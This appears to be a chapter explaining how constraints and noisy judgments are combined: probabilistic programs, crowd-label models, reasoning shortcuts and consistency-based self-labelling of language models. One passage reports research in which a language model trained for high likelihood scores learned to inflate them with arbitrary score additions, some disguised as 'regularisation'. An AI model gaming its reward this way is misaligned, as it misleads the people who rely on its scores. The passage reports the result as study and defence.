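The accuracy formula for exclusions assumes that specialists never misjudge their own field, and least-squares adjustment requires someone to specify each judge's reliability. A *probabilistic program* can estimate the judges' reliability and the correct answers together. Such a program uses random choices to describe how data arise, and a computer can then infer from observed data what probably caused them. The analyst writes both the rules and a description of how judges make mistakes into the program.

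### Discarding worlds that break a rule

Suppose that after a series of tennis finals, several judges each report whether a particular player won. In the program below, `~` draws a value at random, and `require` discards the whole run if its condition is false.

```
for each judge j:
    reliability[j] ~ any value between 0.5 and 1

for each final f:
    for each of the two players i:
        won[f, i] ~ coin toss
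    require exactly one winner in f

for each report by judge j on player i in final f:
    correct ~ true with probability reliability[j]
    simulated = won[f, i] if correct, otherwise the opposite
    require simulated = the report that j really made
```

Each run simulates one possible world. The analyst keeps only the runs in which every final has one winner and the simulated judges make the same reports as the real ones. To find the probability that A won a particular final, the analyst calculates the share of these runs in which A won it. The same runs show how reliable the judges could plausibly be.

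Two reporters with known records cover a final between A and B. Dana, who is right 90 per cent of the time, reports that A won. Emil, who is right 60 per cent of the time, reports that B won. Before the program applies the rule, four worlds are equally likely.

| World | Dana's report | Emil's report | Chance of getting both reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only A won | right (0.9) | wrong (0.4) | 0.36 |
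| Only B won | wrong (0.1) | right (0.6) | 0.06 |
| Both won | right (0.9) | right (0.6) | 0.54 |
| Neither won | wrong (0.1) | wrong (0.4) | 0.04 |

Without the rule, the best explanation of the reports is that both players won. The rule removes the last two rows, so the probability that A won is 0.36/(0.36 + 0.06), or 86 per cent. The probability that B won falls from 60 to 14 per cent. In 1,000 runs of the program, about 500 would satisfy the rule. The simulated reports would match the real ones in about 105 of these, of which A would win 90 and B 15.

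Projection would have lowered 0.9 and 0.6 by equal amounts, to 0.65 and 0.35. The program favours A more strongly because Dana's report gives odds of 9 to 1 for A and Emil's gives only 1.5 to 1 against A, so the combined odds are 6 to 1 for A. The two methods agree when judges estimate quantities with normally distributed errors, the rules are linear equations and the analyst knows nothing else about the quantities. Least-squares adjustment then gives the average of the surviving worlds.

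### Learning reliability from agreement

Analysts often have no record of how reliable their judges are. In 1979 Dawid and Skene showed how to estimate reliability without knowing any of the correct answers. They described each judge by a *confusion matrix*, a table showing how often the judge gives each possible answer for each correct answer, and assumed that judges make their mistakes independently.

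Three judges answering yes-or-no questions are enough to show why this works. Let *c* be twice a judge's accuracy minus 1, so that a guesser has a *c* of 0 and a perfect judge has a *c* of 1. If each judge is equally accurate on both answers, judges *i* and *j* agree with probability

(1 + cᵢcⱼ)/2.

Judges with accuracies of 90, 80 and 60 per cent have *c* values of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2. The 90 and 80 per cent judges agree 74 per cent of the time, the 90 and 60 per cent judges 58 per cent, and the 80 and 60 per cent judges 56 per cent. The analyst can recover the pairwise products of *c*, 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12, from these rates alone, and the best judge's *c* is √(0.48 × 0.16/0.12), or 0.8. The rates would be the same if all three judges were wrong as often as they are now right, so the analyst must also assume that most judges do better than chance. Shared errors would also inflate agreement and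 make the judges look more reliable than they are.

For larger groups, Dawid and Skene used a repeated calculation:

1. Take the majority answer to each question as a first guess.
2. Compare each judge's answers with these guesses to estimate the judge's confusion matrix.
3. Use the matrices to calculate the probability of each answer, as in the example of Dana and Emil.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until they stop changing.

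This lets one good judge outvote several poor ones. If five judges who are each right 60 per cent of the time all agree, they provide combined odds of 1.5⁵, or 7.6 to 1, while Dana alone provides 9 to 1. *Learning from Noisy Crowd Labels with Logics* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2023) compared Dawid and Skene's method with majority voting on 4,999 sentences from film reviews. Online workers had labelled each sentence positive or negative, with an average of five to six labels per sentence. Majority voting was right on 88.6 per cent of the sentences and Dawid and Skene's method on 91.5 per cent.

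A hard constraint gives the analyst another way to measure reliability. Suppose a judge reports on both players in every final, with independent errors. The two reports contradict each other whenever exactly one of them is wrong, which happens with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*) for a judge with accuracy *p*. If 32 per cent of the pairs contradict each other, the judge is right 80 per cent of the time, assuming again that the judge does better than chance. With the rule, one judge is enough, whereas agreement alone required three. But a judge who remembers the first report and makes the second one fit it will appear perfectly accurate.

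### Constraints on pairs of items

People sometimes know how two items are related without knowing the correct label for either. For example, they may know that two GPS traces come from the same lane of a road, but not which lane. *Bayesian Crowdsourcing with Constraints* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2020) adds this kind of knowledge to Dawid and Skene's model. A *must-link* constraint means that two items have the same label, and a *cannot-link* constraint means that they have different labels. If three people label each of two photos joined by a must-link constraint, all six judgments help determine the label the photos share.

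Traganitis and Giannakis's method updates the probability of each label in turn. A must-link constraint adds *ηq* to the logarithm of a label's score, where *q* is the current probability that the linked item has that label. A cannot-link constraint subtracts the same amount. The weight *η* determines how strictly the method enforces the constraints. They tried values from 0.01 to 500 and kept the one whose final labels violated the fewest constraints.

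They also proved a limit on the errors. If an item has *N* must-link constraints and no cannot-link ones, the constraints multiply the upper bound on its label error by

e^(−ηN(1 − 2ε)),

where ε is the bound from the previous round. With η = 1, three constraints and ε = 0.1, the bound falls by 91 per cent. Better labels then give better estimates of the confusion matrices, which improve the labels of items that have no constraints. The proof needs a reasonably accurate starting point, so the researchers started from the results of the unconstrained method.

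They tested the method on ten datasets, ranging from 108 bird photos labeled by 39 annotators to 19,033 documents labeled by 762 annotators. They took the constraints from the known correct labels, so every constraint was true. Accuracy generally improved as they added constraints. Giving the method the correct label of one item usually helped more than giving it one constraint, although constraints did better on two of the yes-or-no datasets. Constraints hardly helped on the largest dataset, where the final labels still violated a substantial share of them.

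Linking items that divided the annotators to items on which they largely agreed worked better than choosing pairs at random, though in most datasets the difference was modest. When the researchers derived every possible constraint from a set of known labels, the constraints were almost as useful as the labels themselves. But 100 labels produce 4,950 constraints, so this result doesn't show that collecting constraints would take less work than collecting labels.

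### Logical rules for crowd labels

Chen and colleagues combined crowd labels with rules about language. For film reviews, they used the rule that a sentence containing "but" has the sentiment of the clause after "but", which is usually true. Their other task was to find names in news text, where annotators tag the first word of an organisation's name as "begin-organisation" and any later words as "inside-organisation". An inside tag can only follow a begin tag or another inside tag of the same type. This is a hard constraint because it follows from the definition of the tags.

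The method first estimates the probability of each label from the crowd's labels, the annotators' confusion matrices and a neural network that reads the text. It then multiplies each label's probability by

e^(−5(1 − v)),

where *v* runs from 0 for a label that breaks the rule completely to 1 for one that satisfies it. This is the formula for a single rule with full weight. A label that breaks the rule loses a factor of 148. If the other evidence favours it by 99 to 1, the rule reverses the verdict, but odds of 999 to 1 are enough to override the rule. The researchers then train the network on a mixture of the original and adjusted probabilities, and repeat the cycle.

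The table compares the trained networks on new sentences. F1 is a score out of 100 that combines the share of names the network finds with the share of its proposed names that are correct.

| | Film reviews, accuracy (%) | Names in news text, F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crowd labels without rules | 78.5 | 60.1 |
| Rules during training only | 78.9 | 62.7 |
| Rules during training and on new sentences | 79.2 | 64.1 |
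| Training on correct labels | 79.3 | 73.0 |

On film reviews there was little to gain, because a network trained on correct labels did only 0.8 points better than one trained on crowd labels without rules. The gap was much larger on names, and the rules closed about 30% of it. With rules, the networks matched the best competing methods using only 3,300 of the 4,999 review sentences and 4,900 of the 5,985 news sentences.

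The researchers also tried a false version of the tagging rule, in which each tag could follow only one kind of tag. An inside-organisation tag, for example, could follow only a begin-organisation tag, so the rule excluded names of three or more words. F1 fell to 50.7 when they used this rule only in training, and to 1.2 when they also applied it to new sentences.

### Cleaning a database

People who enter records in a database are noisy judges too. *PClean* (Lew, Agrawal and colleagues, 2020) is a probabilistic programming language for correcting such records. The user writes a short program that describes what correct databases look like and how errors get into them.

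Suppose 97 records give a clinic's postcode as 02139 and three give it as 02193. A program in which every clinic has one postcode and typists sometimes swap digits would treat the three as typing errors. If those three records also shared a different street name, the program could give more probability to their belonging to a separate clinic with the same name. A majority vote for each clinic name would assign 02139 to all 100 records, even if three belonged to a separate clinic.

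In tests, PClean programs of fewer than 50 lines were about as fast and accurate as the leading data-cleaning systems, and the method could handle millions of records. General-purpose probabilistic programming languages did worse in the same running time. PClean's advantage came from inference methods designed for databases.

### When almost every world breaks the rule

Discarding runs soon becomes impractical. If the tennis program simulates 100 finals, only about one run in 10³⁰ will have exactly one winner in every final. If a program simulates three divisions' revenues as continuous quantities, the revenues will add up to exactly 100 million in practically no runs.

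Sometimes the programmer can avoid the problem by rewriting the program. For example, tossing one coin per final to choose the winner, instead of one per player, ensures that every run obeys the rule. But when many rules overlap, it can be hard to write a program that generates only valid worlds.

Sampling methods reuse promising worlds instead of starting again each time. *Markov chain Monte Carlo* makes small random changes to a world and accepts or rejects each change based on how well the new world explains the data. *Sequential Monte Carlo*, which PClean uses, keeps a population of candidate worlds and copies the better ones as it adds evidence.

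Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025) combined the two in *Language and Experience* to model how people learn a video game from playing it and from another player's advice. A game with five objects has more than 10²⁰ possible sets of rules, but their program kept only 20 candidates at a time. It treated the advice as noisy evidence and used a language model to estimate, for each candidate, the probability that a player who believed those rules would write that advice.

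These methods give up the guarantee of a correct answer in a limited time. The right world may never be among the 20 candidates, and hard constraints can trap a sampler. In the example of Dana and Emil, a sampler that changes one player's result at a time can never move from "only A won" to "only B won", because it would have to pass through a world with two winners or none.

*Compiling the logic* gives an exact answer by turning the rules into a sequence of sums and products that covers every valid world without listing each one. A 64-player knockout has 2⁶³ possible results, but each pair of players can meet in only one match, so a computer working through the bracket round by round can combine all the reports of players' wins with 2,016 calculations, one for each pair. Chen and colleagues used a similar shortcut for their tagging rule, which connects only neighbouring words. The method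 depends on rules that break into small parts. If many rules overlap, the calculation can become almost as long as a list of all the worlds.

The analyst can also soften the rule, as both crowd-labelling methods do, by making worlds that break it unlikely instead of impossible. The sampler then no longer gets stuck, because it can pass through a world with two winners. But invalid answers keep some probability. If the program divided the weight of the two invalid worlds by 148, they would still have about 1 per cent of the total probability. The analyst also has to choose the size of the penalty.

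### Programs written by language models

Writing a probabilistic program takes someone who knows both the subject and the statistics, and such people are scarce too. *From Word Models to World Models* (2023) proposed using a language model to translate ordinary sentences into a probabilistic program, which then does the reasoning. The program's description of the world existed before the translation. In *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (2025), Wong, Collins and colleagues had the language model write this description as well.

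The experiments used short stories about tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon. Each story gave some match results, followed by questions about the athletes' strength, their effort or accuracy in particular matches, and who would win next. A language model, Llama-3.1-70B, translated the results and questions into code, wrote down relevant background knowledge, listed which quantities depended on which, and then wrote the program. The computer ran the program many times, discarded runs that didn't fit the results, and answered the questions from the rest. This was slow enough that the researchers cut the number of samples from 1,000 to 500 in their most complex experiment.

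In the first experiment, with 78 participants, the stories explained how the sport worked. In the second, with 80 participants, they left out most of this explanation. In the last, 20 people judged stories with an added comment from another participant, for example that an athlete had just had an energy drink. The programs' answers were generally closer to people's judgments than the same language model's direct answers, especially in the last experiment, but the two were about equally close on biathlon. The experiments measured how closely the answers matched human judgments, not how accurate they were, so they don't establish that the programs would correct people's mistakes.

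In *LLM-Guided Probabilistic Program Induction for POMDP Model Estimation*, Curtis, Tang and colleagues (2025) had a language model study ten human demonstrations of a task and write short programs for how the task starts, what each action does, what the agent can observe and what earns a reward. A planner then used the programs to choose actions. On simulated navigation tasks and two classic decision problems, this method did at least as well as asking the language model for each action, copying the demonstrations or estimating the probabilities by counting.

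### Checking a program that an AI wrote

A program can run and still describe the situation incorrectly. Wong and colleagues accepted the first program that ran and returned answers. When they read the code, they found that some programs didn't average the rowers' speeds, even though the model had written in its notes that they should. Many also mishandled injuries that should have affected only later matches, until the researchers supplied code for reasoning about time. The researchers expected stronger language models to write better programs.

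Curtis and colleagues tested each program against recorded data and had the language model repair it where it failed. The test measured the share of recorded events to which the program gave a probability above zero, so it could reveal a missing possibility but not a wrong estimate of how likely an event was. In one task, for example, the agent listens at two doors to find out which hides a tiger, and hears correctly 85 per cent of the time. A program that put this figure at 55 per cent would also pass, because it would still allow both correct and incorrect reports.

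*RefineStat* (Kanda, Ugare and Misailovic, 2025) applied stricter checks to programs written by small language models. Without these checks, only 10 to 11 per cent of the programs ran successfully. Checking each statement as the model wrote it, for example that every distribution had valid parameters, raised this to between 45 and 50 per cent. The system then applied seven statistical tests, mostly of whether the sampler had worked properly, and rewrote parts of any program that failed more than two.

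These tests caught programs whose good scores were misleading. On one dataset, an unchecked program had a better predictive score than an expert's program, but its sampler had plainly failed, so the score meant little. With one of the small models, the checked programs predicted about as well as expert-written ones on two of five datasets, better on one and worse on two. Kanda and colleagues also describe a subtler mistake, where a model supplies a variance but the programming language expects a standard deviation. Such a program may run normally while assuming far too much uncertainty.

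If developers train a model to write programs with high scores, it may learn to exploit the scoring. Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis*, rewarded a small language model for programs that gave a high probability to three yes-or-no results. A proper program's probabilities for the eight possible sets of results add up to 1, so its score, the logarithm of one of those probabilities, cannot be above zero. By the fifth training step, both training runs had produced programs that scored above zero. Some later scored between 7 and 20, which corresponds to a "probability" of over 1,000.

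The high-scoring programs used a command that adds an arbitrary amount to the score, sometimes under a harmless-sounding label such as "regularisation". The researchers' instructions had listed this command as allowed. Some programs also counted the same data twice. Karwowski and colleagues designed a restricted language that bans arbitrary additions to the score, requires each data point to count exactly once and allows only proper probability distributions. They proved that the probabilities in any program written in this language add up to 1. Of 1,163 existing statistical models, 62 per cent fitted a practical version of these restrictions with at most minor changes.

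The restrictions would also exclude the line `require exactly one winner` from the tennis program. Half the simulated worlds for a single final break that rule, so the probabilities of all possible reports add up to 0.5 instead of 1. The program would have to choose the winner with a single coin toss, as the rewritten version does.

A program can pass all these checks and still contain the wrong reliabilities for the judges. Suppose an AI writes the program for Dana and Emil but swaps their reliabilities. The program runs, the sampler works and the probabilities add up to 1, but the calculated chance that A won is 14 per cent instead of 86. More reports from Dana and Emil would not expose the mistake, because the two would disagree equally often whichever of them was reliable. The analyst would need a third reporter with independent errors, or someone who knows how some of the finals ended.

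## Training on constraints, and the wrong solutions that also satisfy them

A probabilistic program applies rules to judgments that people have already made. Developers can also train a model with a rule by penalising it whenever its outputs break the rule. This requires no labels, because a computer can calculate the penalty from the outputs alone. But wrong outputs often satisfy the rule too, so developers may need people's judgments to identify the right solution.

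### Turning a rule into a penalty

Developers usually train a neural network by comparing its output with a person's label and adjusting the network slightly to bring the two closer. To train on a constraint, they instead measure how far the output is from satisfying it. If a network reads three divisions' revenues from scanned reports as 50, 30 and 30, and the audited total is 100, the outputs add up to 10 too much, and the adjustment lowers all three a little.

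Stewart and Ermon (2017), in *Label-Free Supervision of Neural Networks with Physics and Domain Knowledge*, describe the goal as finding the network *f* that minimises

Σ g(xᵢ, f(xᵢ)) + R(f),

where g is the penalty for breaking the rule on input xᵢ and R expresses any other preference, for example for simpler networks. They tried this on three vision tasks and used labels only to measure the results.

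In the first task, a network had to find the height of a thrown pillow in each frame of a video. Gravity makes the height follow a parabola of known curvature. The researchers fitted the closest such parabola to the network's outputs for five consecutive frames, then penalized the network for the differences between its outputs and the parabola. The data consisted of 602 images from 65 throws. On new images, the network's heights had a correlation of 90.1 per cent with heights measured by hand, compared with 94.5 per cent for a network trained on labels.

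The known curvature rules out a constant output, but some wrong solutions still fit. The pillow's horizontal position changes at a constant rate, so its height plus any multiple of its horizontal position also follows a parabola of the right curvature. The high correlation suggests that training mostly avoided these solutions.

The second task was to find the horizontal position of a person walking across the picture, using the rule that people walk at a constant speed over short periods. A constant output also satisfies this rule, because its speed is zero, and training always produced one until the researchers changed the penalty. They added a reward for outputs that varied, and a penalty for outputs outside the range from 0 to 10 so that the network couldn't increase the reward without limit by scaling up its outputs. The outputs then had a 95.4 per cent correlation with the true positions.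 A network trained on labels reached only 80.5 per cent because it overfitted the 11 short videos. The 95.4 per cent figure is somewhat inflated, since the researchers fitted a separate scale and offset to each video before scoring.

The third task used pictures of video-game characters in which Peach never appears without Mario. Two networks had to report whether each character was present, and the penalty applied when they reported Peach without Mario. The networks can satisfy this rule by always reporting both characters or by never reporting Peach. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) calls such trivial solutions *constraint satisfaction shortcuts*.

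Stewart and Ermon added three terms to prevent these wrong solutions. One required the same answer when the picture was flipped, one rewarded answers that varied between pictures, and one encouraged the networks to use different combinations of answers. Even then, the second network could have reported Mario whenever both characters were present or both were absent. To prevent this, they made each network base its answer on one small region of the picture, which is enough to recognise a character but not to establish that both are missing. The networks then described all 128 test pictures correctly. Learning failed if any one of the three terms was removed.

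These extra terms are a form of supervision too. Designing them can take a lot of time, though the work doesn't grow with the number of images. Someone also has to notice when a solution is wrong, which is easy when a network gives the same answer to everything and harder when its answers look reasonable.

### Penalties for logical rules

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) reviews the methods that followed. The best-known penalty for breaking logical rules is the *Semantic Loss*, introduced in 2018. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network's outputs satisfy the rule. Suppose a network gives player A a 0.9 chance of having won a tennis final and player B a 0.6 chance. The probability of exactly one winner is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.42, so the loss is 0.87. Lowering B's chance to 0.1 raises the probability to 0.82 and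 reduces the loss to 0.20.

*Logic Tensor Networks* replace true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1. If two statements have degrees *a* and *b*, the statement that at least one of them holds has degree *a* + *b* − *ab*. *Abductive learning* looks for the symbols closest to the network's output that satisfy the rule, and trains the network on them as if a person had supplied them.

A network trained with the Semantic Loss may still break the rule on new inputs. *DeepProbLog* prevents this by building the rule into a final layer that gives every forbidden answer a probability of zero. This guarantees a permitted answer, but the network may still misread the image.

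### When only one answer is left

An answer is *identifiable* if the constraints and judgments together rule out every other answer. Suppose a network is given many pairs of unknown symbols, always one ▲ and one ●. Each symbol stands for 0 or 1, and the only constraint is that each pair adds up to 1.

| Reading of ▲ | Reading of ● | Sum | Satisfies the rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
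| 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | No |

The rule eliminates two readings but can't distinguish the other two. More pairs of the same kind would not help, because each gives the same equation. If the training data also included a pair of ▲s with their sum, 2, then ▲ would have to be 1. But if the data showed only whether the two numbers in each pair were equal, a pair of ▲s would not help, because they are equal whether ▲ is 0 or 1.

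Chen and Zhang (2020), in *Physics-constrained indirect supervised learning*, ran into the same ambiguity. They trained a network to estimate rock strength from measurements in 39 wells in North Dakota, with no strength values to learn from. The penalty came from equations linking strength to sound measurements in the same wells, and it stayed the same if every prediction changed sign. Half of the 50 training runs found the true solution, and the other half found the same solution with its sign reversed. Chen and Zhang could tell the two apart because they knew from physics whether strength should rise or fall with the sound measurements. The penalty also tended to shrink the outputs towards zero, which they prevented by rescaling at every step.

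With more symbols, there can be many more readings. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) considers four symbols that stand for 0, 1, 2 and 3 in some order. The first and last add up to 3, and so do the middle two. Eight readings satisfy these rules. Labelling the second symbol as 1 makes the third 2, which leaves two possible orders for the others. (Takemura and colleagues give the number left as four, which is correct only if two symbols may stand for the same number.) Labelling the first or last symbol then determines the other.

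Checking only for pairs of numbers that could be swapped can miss other readings of the symbols that satisfy the constraints. For example, three symbols could stand for the hours 0, 1 and 2 on a three-hour clock, with the rule that each symbol is one hour after the previous one and the first is one hour after the last. Moving every symbol on by an hour satisfies this rule, even though swapping any two numbers breaks it. Takemura and colleagues wrote a program that searches for all the alternative readings, and proved that deciding whether only one reading is left is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

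### Choosing a reading with noisy judgments

Noisy judgments can settle what the rule leaves open. Suppose 101 people each label one symbol, independently, and each is right 60 per cent of the time. Someone who labels a ▲ as 1 and someone who labels a ● as 0 are both voting for the same reading. The majority chooses the true reading with probability

Σ (101 choose k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 51 to 101,

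which is about 98 per cent. The network then reads every symbol correctly, including those that nobody labelled. In the other 2 per cent of cases it reads every symbol wrongly. With only 11 labels, the majority would be right about 75 per cent of the time.

This works only if the judges do better than chance and their errors are independent. If each judge were right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority would choose the wrong reading 98 per cent of the time. If most of the judges had learned that ▲ means 0 when it means 1, more labels would only make the wrong choice more certain.

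There must also be few consistent readings, or at least few that are nearly the same as the true one. Braverman and Mossel's bound for wrong rankings applies here too, with γ again the judges' margin over one half. If *M* wrong readings each disagree with the true one on at least *D* of the judged items, the probability that any of them fits the judgments as well is at most

M e^(−2Dγ²).

For judges who are right 60 per cent of the time, a million wrong readings and 1,000 disagreements, this is 0.2 per cent. The number of judgments needed therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of readings, as long as the readings differ widely. A wrong reading that differs only on a rare symbol can't be excluded until people have judged that symbol many times. Similarly, Takemura and colleagues find that the number of error-free labels needed grows logarithmically in favourable cases, but that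 people must label every ambiguous symbol in the worst case.

Finally, the network must have learned to tell the symbols apart. Marconato and colleagues note that if a network has only shuffled the symbols' names, developers can rename them after training. If it gives two different symbols the same name, renaming can't separate them.

### Reasoning shortcuts

In *neuro-symbolic* systems, a neural network identifies concepts in an input, such as the digits in a picture, and fixed rules then derive an answer from them. Developers usually train the whole system on answers alone, because labelling every concept costs too much. A *reasoning shortcut* is a solution that reaches the right answers from the wrong concepts.

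Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, give the example of a self-driving car that must stop for pedestrians and for red lights. A network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights still stops every time, so testing the car's decisions would not reveal the problem. But if developers reuse the network in an ambulance that is allowed to cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance might drive at pedestrians. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) argues that such shortcuts can affect any training method whose penalty doesn't reflect the quality of the learned concepts.

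To count the possible shortcuts, we can list every way of replacing the true concepts with others and keep those that leave all the training answers unchanged. If *n_y* combinations of concepts lead to answer *y*, all combinations occur in training, and the network can confuse any combination with any other, the number of solutions is the product of

n_y^(n_y)

over all the answers. Take three bits, each 0 or 1, where the answer is whether their sum is odd or even. Four combinations lead to each answer, so there are 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 solutions, and all but one are shortcuts.

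The number of solutions that fit the constraints falls sharply if the network must read each bit separately and in the same way. It can't read 0 as 1, because 0, 0, 0 would then have a sum of 3, and its sum must be even. The sum of 0, 0, 1 must be odd, so the network has to read 1 as 1, which leaves only the true solution. With two bits instead of three, swapping 0 and 1 would still satisfy the constraints.

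Marconato and colleagues' formula gives a solution count of more than 900 digits for a set of real driving scenes with 21 yes-or-no concepts.

### How often networks learn shortcuts

A network may not learn a shortcut even when one is possible, so Marconato and colleagues trained networks with DeepProbLog, the Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks until they had 30 with nearly perfect answers for each method and task. Every network learned a shortcut on the three-bit task. On adding two handwritten digits, between 83 and 100 per cent did, depending on the method. The training data contained every combination of bits or digits, so more data would not have helped. When the researchers made the networks process each bit or digit separately, none learned a shortcut.

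Separate processing wasn't enough when the training data left out some combinations. In another experiment, the networks were trained on only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, each made up of two even digits or two odd ones. A network could then mistake 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 for 5, 7, 9, 1 and 3 and still get every sum of even digits right. The table shows the networks' F1 scores, out of 100, for identifying digits with several remedies.

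| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Encouraging use of all digits | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Labels for 4 and 9 | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Both | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| Both, plus redrawing the picture | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

Without a remedy, the networks scored between 85 and 99 on the sums but got almost every digit wrong. The last remedy requires the network to reconstruct the picture from the digits it identified. This discourages it from giving two digits the same name but doesn't prevent it from swapping their names.

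The labels for 4 and 9 leave only one consistent reading of the digits. Once 4 is known, the sum of 4 and 6 determines 6, which in turn determines 0, and the remaining digits follow in the same way. But the labels helped little on their own. With DeepProbLog, for example, the trained network misread even 4 and 9 and got some sums wrong. Identifiability ensures that no wrong reading fits perfectly, but training can still stop at one that fits imperfectly.

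### Removing shortcuts

A second rule can remove the shortcuts that the first one allows. Marconato and colleagues trained networks on three pairs of digits (0 and 1, 0 and 2, and 1 and 3). Reading 0, 1, 2 and 3 as 1, 0, 1 and 4 gives the right sums, and networks trained on sums scored 0 on the digits. Products alone aren't enough because 0 times anything is 0, so a network can get the products right without recognising a 2. But the false reading that gives the right sums makes the product of 0 and 2 equal 1 instead of 0. Networks trained on both sums and products scored between 98 and 100 on the digits with all three methods. The difficulty is finding a second task that uses the same concepts and excludes the shortcuts the first one allows.

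Developers can also add a rule to the existing task. For the self-driving car, Marconato and colleagues' 2025 review suggests specifying that red and green lights are mutually exclusive, so that the model can no longer label a pedestrian in front of a green light as a red light. This doesn't work for addition, because any change to the rule of addition would make it a different operation.

Labelling the concepts directly is the most reliable remedy, but it is expensive and its results depend on the accuracy of the labels. In the driving scenes, DeepProbLog trained on the correct actions alone scored 71.4 for actions and 39.4 for concepts. Adding concept labels raised the concept score to 60.5 but lowered the action score slightly, to 68.2. The network still learned a shortcut for left turns, because it learned a systematic error in the labels. In many images, the annotators had marked the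 relevant concepts as absent when they were present.

A few labelled examples of each concept can sometimes replace full labelling. The network then identifies a concept by how close an image is to those examples. According to the 2025 review, this removes as many shortcuts as full labelling if images of different concepts form clearly separate groups, but it did not prevent shortcuts in the driving scenes.

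If people can label only a few concepts, it helps to know which ones are ambiguous. A network's confidence is a poor guide to this. In the example of ▲ and ●, a suitable output would give each consistent reading a probability of 0.5. But many networks give each symbol a separate probability and treat the symbols as independent. If each symbol gets 0.5, half of the probability falls on the pairs 0, 0 and 1, 1, which break the rule. Training therefore penalises the network for being uncertain but not for being certain of the wrong reading.

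A method called *bears* addresses this by training five to ten networks that all give the right answers but differ as much as possible in their concepts. In the driving example, one network may mistake pedestrians for red lights and another may do the reverse, while all of them recognise green lights. Because the networks disagree about pedestrians and red lights, people should label those first. In tests, choosing what to label this way removed shortcuts with fewer labels than choosing by a single network's uncertainty.

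## Logical consistency as a supervision signal for language models

The networks that learned to read digits from sums started with no information about digits, so a wrong reading that satisfied the rules scored as well as the right one. A pretrained language model has been trained only to predict text, but in doing so it has learned a lot about arithmetic, popular misconceptions and the kinds of answer people find helpful. Researchers have therefore tried letting such a model label its own training examples, with logical rules limiting which labels it can choose.

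### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced a method of this kind, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). It starts from a list of unlabelled claims, such as proposed solutions to school mathematics problems, and looks for the set of true-or-false labels D with the highest score

U(D) = αP(D) − I(D).

The first term measures how well the model can predict each label from the others:

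P(D) = Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other claims and their labels).

To calculate the first term, the computer hides one label yᵢ, shows the model the claim xᵢ along with all the other claims and their labels, and records the probability that the model gives to the hidden label. It does this for every claim and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities. The total is high if the labels follow a pattern that the model recognises, such as "true if the arithmetic is right". Labelling every claim "true" is also an easy pattern, so the second term, I(D), counts contradictions. For example, the labels contradict each other if two different answers to one problem are both marked as right, or if "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" are both marked as true.

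Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with two pairs of opposite claims about which of two things is more harmless. One pair compares lying with honesty, and the other compares cheating on software tests with writing correct code. There are 16 ways to label the four claims true or false, but only four follow the rule that opposite claims get opposite labels. Of those four, the two that group honesty with correct code score higher on predictability. These two are mirror images, and one scores higher than the other because of what the model has learned about the word "harmless".

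With 2,000 claims there are 2²⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of labels, so ICM searches step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few claims, typically eight.
2. Pick another claim, preferably one that a rule connects to a labelled claim, and give it the label that the model finds most probable.
3. If two labels now contradict each other, try every consistent pair of labels for those two claims and keep the pair with the highest score.
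4. If the change raises the score, keep it. If it lowers the score by Δ, keep it with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T starts at 10 and falls as the search goes on.

At the start, the search has a 61 per cent chance of keeping a change that lowers the score by 5. After 1,000 steps, the chance is about 2 per cent. The search can therefore escape from a bad set of labels early on. It can also return to a claim and change its label.

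The repair in step 3 enforces the rules more than the penalty does. With α at 50, its usual starting value, raising the probability of one label from 0.90 to 0.94 adds 2.2 to the score. Removing a contradiction adds only 2, because I(D) counts each contradictory pair twice, once in each order. Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score without the repair step left many contradictions.

### How the model's labels compared with people's

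The researchers used the labels to train or prompt Llama models and measured accuracy on new examples, in per cent.

| Task | No labels | GPT-4o's labels | Correct or human labels | ICM's labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is this solution to a school mathematics problem right? (GSM8K) | 48 | 75.1 | 78.1 (correct) | 77.0 |
| Is this answer true or a common misconception? (TruthfulQA) | 60 | 81.9 | 92.0 (correct) | 90.9 |
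| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 50 | 65.2 | 65.5 (human) | 68.0 |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | about 65 | 77.0 | 80.5 (correct) | 79.7 |

On Alpaca, the labels the model generated with ICM beat crowdsourced ones by 2.5 points. Each crowdsourced training label came from one person, while each test label was the majority judgment of four people. ICM therefore outperformed single, unchecked judgments, but might not have outperformed several judgments combined.

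On the blog posts, the model did better than people. Five annotators chose the right author for 60 per cent of 100 test pairs, and for 53.8 per cent of the 48 pairs the researchers used as prompt examples. The annotators' labels were perfectly consistent, so the rule that "A rather than B" excludes "B rather than A" could not have exposed any of their mistakes.

The consistency rules mattered most where the search was prone to giving every claim the same label. Without the rules, this almost always happened on Alpaca but rarely on TruthfulQA, where accuracy fell only moderately. Wen and colleagues credit most of the method's success to mutual predictability.

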